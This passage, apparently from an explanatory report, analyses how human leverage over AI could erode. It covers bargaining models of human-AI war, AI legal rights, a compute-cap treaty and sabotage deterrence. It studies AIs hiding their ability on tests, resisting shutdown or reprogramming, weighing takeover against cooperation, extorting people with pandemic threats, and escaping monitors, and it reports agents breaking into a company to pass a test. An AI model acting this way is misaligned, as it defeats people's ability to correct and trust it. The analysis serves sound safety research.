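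The argument is especially strong for armies, because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with obedient autonomous weapons would not need soldiers' consent. Humanity would still have its weapons, but soldiers' refusal would no longer protect most people from the few who commanded them.

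One objection is that rights may outlast the need that helped to create them. States already manage with far fewer soldiers than they once did, and after the United States ended conscription in 1973, its citizens kept the vote and their public pensions. However, the volunteers who replaced the conscripts were still citizens who could refuse an unlawful order, and the government still needed everyone else's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing all of these safeguards at once.

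Another reply is that armies will need people for a long time. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI works well in business because companies have plenty of data, frequent practice and laws they can rely on, whereas war is rare, confusing and largely lawless. New machines also tend to create new work for people, as cars created a need for mechanics and petrol stations. On this view, an army that adopts AI will need people to maintain it, interpret its output and adapt it when the enemy changes tactics. The article treats victories like Cortés's over the Aztecs as rare exceptions, because armies have strong reasons to adapt.

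Its main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and could never test the system in realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, such as those made by programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

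Parnas's argument still applies to AI that learns from data, since nobody can collect data from a war that has not happened. It shows that a fully automated defence would be unreliable, but a government might build one anyway, and an unreliable autonomous weapon could still kill many people.

There is also recent evidence that the Pentagon adopts new technology slowly. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of equipment for stopping drones, which suggests that approvals had been slow. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of such weapons should now take no more than ten days, and his office must be told of any request that has gone unanswered for 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) finds that the department appears to be fitting autonomous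 systems into the existing services rather than replacing those services.

These delays give people time, but officials are working hard to shorten them, and commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the new equipment. Dependence can also grow while adoption is slow. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* acknowledges, armed forces grew steadily more dependent on information systems over the same decades that ambitious plans for automation disappointed. Armed forces could therefore lose the ability to fight without AI long before AI can fight on its own.

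## Two bargaining models: what human power is worth as AI grows stronger

An army can protect its country without fighting. If a war would badly hurt both sides, each has a reason to settle, and the side that would probably win can ask for better terms. Human power might protect people from AI in the same way. Two formal models show how this protection could fail. In one, people and AI systems go to war even though both would be better off at peace. In the other, they keep the peace, but on terms that leave people worse off than before AI existed.

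### How a bargain can prevent a war

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a 1995 model by the political scientist James Fearon. The model was meant to explain why rational opponents ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, plan around what their opponents will do, and have goals that conflict with human goals. He does not apply the model to far stronger AI, which would have no more need to bargain with humans than people have to bargain with ants when they step on an anthill.

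Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything. (Goldstein instead has the war destroy a percentage of the resources, but a fixed cost makes the arithmetic simpler.) If humans win with probability p, fighting is worth

100p − 10 to humans, and 100(1 − p) − 10 to AI.

If both sides put humans' chance of winning at 90 percent, fighting is worth 80 to humans and nothing to AI. Any split that gives humans between 80 and 100 is at least as good as war for both sides. The range of these deals is 20 wide, which is the total value a war would destroy.

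Now suppose humans still expect to win with 90 percent probability, but AI puts its own chance at 40 percent. Humans demand at least 80 and AI demands at least 30. These demands add up to 110, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal is possible.

With these losses from fighting, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 120 percent or less, and in this example they add up to 130. If each side's losses were 15 instead, humans would settle for 75 and AI for 25, and a deal would just be possible. Human weapons can therefore help keep the peace even when the sides disagree about who would win, if AI expects losses from them.

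### Why the two sides might disagree about the odds

Goldstein calls this kind of disagreement an information failure, and thinks it unusually likely between humans and AI. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war. The two sides have never fought, and they might fight mainly over data and computer networks, where past wars are a poor guide. Developers don't fully understand how their models reach decisions, and a model that behaves predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, shows how uncertain measurements of AI ability can be even when a model has no opponent.

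Two sides that are equally unsure who would win may still agree on the odds, so uncertainty alone does not cause a war. Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AI systems might disagree about the odds. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people, each side may bluff, and many people may be overconfident because they see AI as a mere tool. If humans are certain of victory, they will demand at least 90 in the example above, and any AI that puts its own chance above 20 percent will refuse. Taking humanity's superiority for granted could therefore make a war more likely.

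These reasons are plausible, but some facts count against them. AI models learn from human writing, so they may judge military strength much as people do. Developers can also test and copy their models, which no government can do with a foreign army. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, more research into how models work internally, and war games that involve AI systems.

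### Why a shrinking lead tempts the leader to strike

Two sides can agree on each side's chance of winning a war and still fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose that humans and AI divide 100 units now and another 100 in five years, and that a war now would settle both divisions. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning now but only a 30 percent chance later.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 now. In five years AI will expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will leave humans at most 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 140 to humans, so they do better by attacking now.

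An immediate war leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. AI expects only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from the war. If it could promise humans 90 each time, humans would get 180 in total and AI would get 20. But AI faces a commitment problem, because in five years it could get at least 60 by threatening war, and humans would have no way to hold it to the promised 10. An AI that foresees a human attack also has a reason to strike first.

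The size of the power shift matters. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, they could get up to 70 in the later division, and peace would be worth as much to them as war. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. Sudden shifts are more dangerous. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

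Goldstein expects AI's power to rise because models improve predictably with more data and computing, sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and increasingly help build their successors. METR's time horizons have so far grown steadily rather than abruptly, but doubling every few months can still be too fast for negotiations to keep up.

People are building their own rival and can stop, an option a declining state rarely has. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI improves and how far AI systems may improve other AI systems. This would do much less harm than a war, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can pause for a few weeks. A longer halt would be harder, because the people who could order it would often profit from continuing.

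Some compromises would shift power between people and AI. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, while one that is allowed to improve itself, even a little, becomes stronger. Goldstein therefore expects these two issues, which people would most want to settle, to be especially hard to agree on.

### Keeping a war limited

Opponents who do fight can still agree on limits, such as sparing each other's cities. Goldstein uses a game to illustrate why this is difficult. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 0.4q from holding back and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from total war. Holding back is better only if q is more than one half, so limits depend on each side trusting the other to respect them.

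The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents find such limits through focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples include a shoreline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or farmland that humans could offer to spare in return for the same restraint. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, and biological weapons would not harm AI systems.

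Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for instance by separating civilian from military AI or giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A border might help keep a war limited, but it would also give AI systems the defended headquarters that is hard to account for in Karnofsky's scenario. That seems a large risk to take to limit a war that may never happen, especially while people can still switch AI systems off.

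### When peace leaves people worse off

In his preprint on human-AI mutualism, Mohseni examines the terms of the peaceful bargain. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down the shop is better off than without the deal, but worse off than if the gang had never arrived.

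Mohseni compares people's position under the bargain with their position before AI. Humans get a share x of all resources and AI gets the rest. The value of that share to humans is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which means that people can now live as well as before on less. The share they need, x_h, satisfies

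1 − e^(−s·x_h) = 1 − e^(−1), so s·x_h = 1 and x_h = 1/s.

If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them.

An AI that does not care about people will pay them only for what they contribute. Mohseni uses θ (theta) for the AI's independence, the share of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If an AI with capability κ (kappa) pays humans a share x of its output that is large enough to keep them working, it keeps κ(1 − x). If it works alone, it gets κθ. It therefore gains from paying humans only if x is less than 1 − θ. Capability cancels out, so a more capable AI that needs people just as much would be willing to pay them the same share.

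People also have leverage if they can do damage when talks fail. Mohseni writes γ (gamma) for that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An uncaring AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

With s = 10 and a fully independent AI (θ = 1), this requires γ to be greater than 0.1. Suppose that people can destroy a fixed 5 units of the AI's output, however capable it becomes:

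| AI capability | γ | Is γ above 0.1? | Value of s at which people would still be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Yes | Above 2 |
| 50 | 0.1 | No, exactly equal | Above 10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | No | Above 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | No | Above 200 |

The last column matters because s may rise too. AI that invents better crops and medicines lets people live well on less, so they need less leverage. In this example people lose only if AI's capability grows faster than the productivity of what they keep.

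Assuming that the damage is fixed is also pessimistic. If people can switch off half of the data centres an AI runs on, they can destroy half of its output whether it produces 10 units or 1,000, and γ remains 0.5. People lose this power when the AI spreads to machines they can't find or reach, or when they come to depend on the data centres, as armed forces might. The Hugging Face agents had very little such protection, because one company could end all their runs.

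### Why leverage may still bring a poor deal

Even if a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining power covers advantages such as patience and speed. Mohseni proves that if an AI doesn't care about people and has nearly all the bargaining power, it would leave them with either what they would have if talks failed or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger. If people would lose half of what they had before AI in a conflict, and it takes very little to keep them working, they end up with about half of what they had. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely.

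In Mohseni's main illustration, AI triples human productivity, so people need a third of all resources to maintain their former position. They could in principle get that much until the AI's independence reached two thirds. But the AI's bargaining power also rises as it becomes more independent, and people fall below their former position when its independence is only about one third. He chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, so they aren't a forecast of when it might happen.

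### Promises, hidden abilities and chokepoints

Mohseni's model has its own version of the commitment problem. After a first bargain, humans can halt AI development and keep their current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later terms to be worse for them. Halting can leave both sides worse off than if they had continued and fairly divided what the stronger AI produced. A binding promise from the AI would avoid this loss, but the AI might one day outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore wants people to build safeguards that make such promises binding while they still have leverage.

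Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one worked example, Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power and counted the cases in which humans halted even though halting left both sides worse off. Humans did this in 65 percent of cases when the AI did not care about people at all, and in 86 percent when its alignment was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The partly aligned AI gave people better terms at first, so they had more to lose by going on. The wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment was nearly perfect.

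People also need to know how capable the AI is to halt it at the right time. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, an AI that values continuing has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. If continuing is worth 100 to it and the tests catch 40 percent of attempts to hide ability, it will hide its ability whenever the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 60. Mohseni concludes that hidden ability is not evidence of misalignment, and that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

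The result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common and even an aligned AI values its own survival enough to deceive people. Developers might be able to train a model that prefers honesty to survival. But researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests, so developers can't assume that an unimpressive score reflects a model's full ability.

Control of a chokepoint is valuable only to those who can't be undercut. If two countries sell the AI the same chips, each will undercut the other until neither gets more than it would have without a deal. Even if the AI needs chips desperately, it can turn down either seller and buy from the other. The sellers could keep their leverage by acting together.

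In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control the computing that the AI depends on. They remain better off than before, even without any goodwill from the AI, until its independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to remain better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5. The gap comes from his assumption that the majority bargain less effectively and would lose more in a conflict. When he made the groups equal in both respects, the majority needed no alignment at that level of independence. Still, the example suggests that controls on chips protect the public only if those who hold the controls use them for the public's benefit.

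### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

| Subject | Proved within the model | Assumed about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | An uncaring AI leaves people better off than before only while their leverage exceeds the share they need | Human leverage falls as AI capability grows |
| Alignment | An independent AI with insatiable goals must be almost perfectly aligned as its capability grows | AI's goals are insatiable |
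| Bargaining | People's share never rises when the AI gains independence or bargaining power | AI gains both as it becomes more capable |
| Competition among AIs | Misaligned versions spread unless the expected penalty is large enough | Versions that keep more resources spread faster |

The assumption about leverage matters most because, without it, the rest of the argument has little bearing on people's future. Mohseni defends it by pointing to AI that could do all human work and robots that could make and maintain chips. He acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might always need people.

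An AI's capability and its independence from people can also grow at very different speeds. An AI can write software for a week without help and still depend entirely on people to repair the power lines. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from people. This would usefully add to METR's time horizons, which do not measure how long AI could keep its own data centres running.

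### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to do so. Most people today never think about hunter-gatherers, who have no power to obstruct their plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

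*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) supports part of this with a model of an AI that earns 1 unit at each step and values each later step 1 percent less than the one before. At each step, there is a 1 percent chance that people will shut it down. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI. Taking over is worth 99 units minus whatever it loses by trying, so it will try if it would lose less than about 49. If there is no risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100 units and the AI has no reason to take over.

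Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes conflict look more attractive than it would be. He also leaves out anything the AI could gain by taking people's land or energy, and that possible gain is the main reason to doubt Barnett. Modern societies rarely needed to defeat hunter-gatherers to govern themselves, but they took most of the hunter-gatherers' land anyway.

Barnett anticipates a similar objection about wild animals, which people often kill just by clearing forests. He replies that humans can negotiate agreements, that they might enhance their abilities, and that AI systems might protect weaker agents because they too will one day be weaker than newer models. Negotiation helps people only if they have something to offer or threaten. The argument about newer models is stronger, but AI systems could protect older AI systems without protecting humans.

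Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. He thinks an AI with insatiable goals would want people's resources too, and could take them without violence by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. Most of the horse and mule population of the United States disappeared simply because farmers and carriers came to use tractors and other machines instead.

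The threat of shutdown protects people in Mohseni's model but provokes the AI in Saklakov's, and the difference is when people carry it out. An AI has a reason to keep an agreement if people will shut it down only for breaking it, but it gains nothing by cooperating if it risks shutdown however it behaves. For the threat to be useful, people would need to be able to tell whether the AI had broken the agreement, and the AI would need to believe that they would leave it running if it kept the agreement.

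### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI with limited wants would be much less dangerous in Mohseni's model. He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, first with the value of the AI's goal growing with its capability and then without that growth. With growth, 42 percent of combinations required alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, while none required as much as 0.9 without it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the settings and are not probabilities.

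Economic growth could have a similar effect, because the cost of feeding everyone might be trivial to an AI that controlled a vastly larger economy. Mohseni agrees that growth reduces how much an AI would need to care about people to feed them, but a fully independent AI that didn't care about them at all would still lose something by doing so. Unless people could punish it for refusing, it would have no reason to accept even a tiny cost.

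People may also want to be able to correct an AI, not just live comfortably beside it. Any AI with a goal has some reason to resist correction, and the more effective the correction is, the more the AI must care about people to accept it. Limited goals don't guarantee good behaviour before then either. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company when they were only trying to pass a test.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

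Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to prevent conflict by changing the law. At present, companies own AI systems. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist shutdown or reprogramming, and the owner has a reason to act first. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

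Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would not help much either, since people could withdraw it later, and it would help the AI only by making people worse off. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade.

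No court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts because less is at stake. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence.

Trade protects people only while it is worth more to the AI than what it could take by force. Suppose an AI could seize property worth 60 or keep trading indefinitely for a gain of 5 a year, and it values each year's gain 5 percent less than the year before. Trading is then worth 5 / 0.05 = 100, so the AI gains more by staying peaceful. If human work later adds only 1 a year, trading is worth 20, and the AI gains more by seizing the property.

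Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their labor for a long time. Even if AI became better at everything, its time might be so valuable that it paid people to do the less valuable work. Mohseni replies that this might not earn them enough. People would stay as well off as before only if their contribution exceeded the share of resources they needed, and competition among workers could push their pay below that. He also notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which may need nothing from people.

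Barnett supports the proposal alongside technical controls on AI. He gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can make them openly and has less reason to deceive anyone. A commenter on his post objects that such an AI could make even more paperclips if it owned property and also secretly started a pandemic that benefited it. Even with property rights, the AI would have a motive to break any rule that still stood in its way.

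The same commenter points out that a bargain that prevents war can amount to extortion. An AI could agree not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and five minutes later it or another AI could ask for more. Barnett thinks people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the whole economy richer. That is possible but not guaranteed. In Mohseni's model, AI can make everything more productive and still leave people with less than they had if they have too little leverage to claim a share.

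Legal rights for AI systems could also weaken the leverage people have now. An AI with money and contracts could openly rent computers, hire staff and buy land, which would make the headquarters Karnofsky describes much easier to obtain. Salib and Goldstein reply that the incentives for peace would outweigh this danger. That may be true while AI systems still need people. Granting these rights is therefore safest when people have the least need to do so, and withdrawing them later could start the conflict they were meant to prevent.

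Hanson hopes robots will respect people's property because robots and people share a legal system, but someone would have to enforce the law. People can do it themselves while they have leverage. Once they lose it, Mohseni argues, enforcement must come from either another AI, whose attitude to people then matters, or a limit built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

### Whether AI, or humanity, would act as one side

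Both models mostly treat AI as a single party. Goldstein argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to fight a war, since many human wars are civil wars and loosely organised guerrillas can do great damage. He suggests keeping AI systems diverse, so that they can't cooperate as easily, and giving them ties to particular countries. The Hugging Face agents give some support to both his worry and his remedy, since hundreds of them cooperated but some refused to take part.

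In Mohseni's model, rivalry between AI systems would help people because the AIs would bid more for human work, up to its full value. But that value falls to zero once AI no longer needs people.

AI systems could also police one another, as LeCun hopes. Suppose aligned AIs give people 10 percent of their own resources, misaligned AIs give nothing, and monitors confiscate half the resources of each misaligned AI they catch. The monitors must catch more than a fifth of the misaligned AIs to keep them from growing faster than the aligned ones. This protection can fail if the monitors come from the same AI population. If their detection rate would be 80 percent in a fully aligned population, misaligned AIs die out when they make up less than three quarters of the population and take over when they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population.

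Both models also treat humanity as a single party that can decide to attack or to halt AI development. In practice, rival companies and governments would make that decision, and some of them would expect to gain by continuing while the others stopped. They could all see humanity's lead shrinking and still fail to act, because each was more afraid of losing its lead over the others.

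## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: what control over AI development requires

Governments that distrust one another might still agree to stop AI development if each could check that the others had stopped too. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

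Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. But the newer draft is detailed enough to show what people would have to do to control AI development and which of their powers they would need.

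### What people could still train

The draft limits the computing used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

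The cap is a hundred times lower than the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Governments could not recall the many models whose weights anyone can download, but they could try to stop people from improving them much. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

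These limits rely on governments' legal power over companies, and on existing models being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence. That is harder to believe now that METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI. If models people already have can do much of the research that leads to better ones, governments would also have to monitor what people use them for. Scher and colleagues expect that to be more invasive, and do not know how hard it would be.

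### Why chips are a chokepoint

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three of its plants can run. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need.

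Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This plan relies on the power of a few governments over a few companies. One of those governments is Taiwan's, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also note that China is starting to make its own AI chips. Control over the Dutch and Taiwanese companies matters less as China makes more of them.

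Monitoring chip factories wouldn't cover the chips people already own, so each country would have to find, within 120 days, every cluster (a connected group of chips) with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials could look for them using sales records, electricity readings and interviews with people who build data centres. Owners could keep their chips, but they might have to move small clusters into a larger, registered data centre and use them remotely.

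Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The other times in this table are scaled from that figure, and the last column gives the team's estimates of how hard a cluster of each size is to find.

| Size of hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | How easily governments could find it |
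|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | They would not need to |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Quite hard at smaller sizes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easily |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty in under two weeks, but would take about three years to repeat one of today's largest training runs. Governments would probably miss some violations but catch anything that resembled current frontier development.

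The search would have to be very thorough, though. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the world had computing power equal to roughly 11 to 17 million H100s. If officials missed one chip in a thousand, the equivalent of 11,000 to 17,000 H100s would remain, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in ten to fifteen weeks. The holders would first have to bring the chips together in a data centre, which would be hard to hide at that size.

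Buyers can get around controls on chips, as American experience shows. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that American officials see a higher risk of chips being illegally diverted to China through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies also rent computing from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

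Rented chips are a smaller problem for a treaty than smuggled ones because they stay in buildings that inspectors could visit. But inspectors can't tell from a chip's location who is using it or what for.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the work an operator had declared to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so linking chips with slow cables might allow people to use AI but not to train it. If inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

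In time, the chips might report their own use. Scher and colleagues expect that developing a reporting mechanism that a skilled government could not secretly defeat will take two to five years. Until then, the treaty would rely on physical access, and governments would resist letting foreign inspectors into their military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at those sites.

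### How a fixed cap wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap C can do the work that once took

C × g^t

If the work that a given amount of computing can do triples each year, it grows 27-fold in three years, and if it increases 16-fold each year, it grows 4,096-fold over the same period.

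Nobody knows the true rate precisely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from newer models that matched older ones with less training. The yearly savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the data were sparse and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable.

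*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. It cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For tiny models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year gain may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly gain | Source | Gain after three years | Time until a run at the cap equals a 10^26 run today |
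|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tiny models | 2.5 | 15 years |
| 2 to 6 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 to 216 | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 27 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1,000 | 2 years |
| 16 | Illustration | 4,096 | 20 months |
| 400 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, highest | 64 million | 9 months |

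The lowest rate isn't very reassuring, because in about a week 16 H100s can train a model with a million times as much computing as those tiny models used. An average may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, which today's language models use. Another change of that size could undo years of protection with almost no warning.

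A cap would still slow development a great deal. The computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold over three years. Under a fixed cap, only efficiency would improve, for a 27-fold gain over the same three years.

Registration would also have to become stricter. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years 16 H100s could do what takes 432 today. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and they do not think governments could or should monitor those.

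### Controlling research and the people who do it

The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across many small scattered clusters, and on better AI chips. Research on AI for particular uses, such as discovering drugs or modelling the climate, would remain legal. Each government would have to punish violations. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI.

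Here the treaty depends on governments' power over people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could monitor that many people and could pay them to do other work. In 1994, governments set up an international centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

This part of the treaty is probably the easiest to evade, because developing a new idea doesn't require a factory. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of them with ordinary computers might develop an approach that needs far less computing. AI could make the group even smaller. If a coding agent can do the work of several colleagues, fewer people have to keep the secret, and fewer might have second thoughts and report it.

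### Inspection and enforcement

If one member suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and would face at most 20 inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve each one by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by relying on each country's spies and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

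The treaty's deadlines are another difficulty. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the cap in 36 hours.

The treaty's penalties begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could decide on its own to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, including one in a country that never signed. The member would need credible evidence and would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

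This threat is the most direct use of military superiority in the plan, and it would probably work against a small country. But the United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the threat is weakest against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another by sabotage even without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

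If one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear that it will lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest. The rivals would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, starting with covert interference in its training runs and going as far as strikes on its data centres. A state that expects this has less to gain from rushing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in roughly this position.

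A simple example shows how reliable the sabotage must be. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and rivals would stop it with probability s. The state expects to gain

100(1 − s) − 20

so it is better off not trying only if s is above 0.8. If better methods cut the cost to 5, s must be above 0.95. Cheaper training therefore weakens deterrence as well as a compute cap. It also allows smaller projects, which are harder to find and sabotage.

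The strategy could also start a war. Governments can see a rival's data centres, but they can't easily see how close the rival is to superintelligence, and they may disagree about what counts as rushing. A state that believes its rival is months away has a reason to attack now. This is Goldstein's problem of the shrinking lead, but between two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this temptation and mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in the late 1940s argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons. A state under attack would also have to guess whether the missiles were meant only for its computers.

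To lower these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance what responses to expect, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. That last step requires much of the inspection that Scher and colleagues propose in their treaty, which also authorises much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The main difference is that the treaty bans large training runs for everyone, so a government could point to a numerical limit that its rival had exceeded. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, states would keep competing and would have to judge for themselves when a rival had gone too far.

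### What governments had done by November 2026

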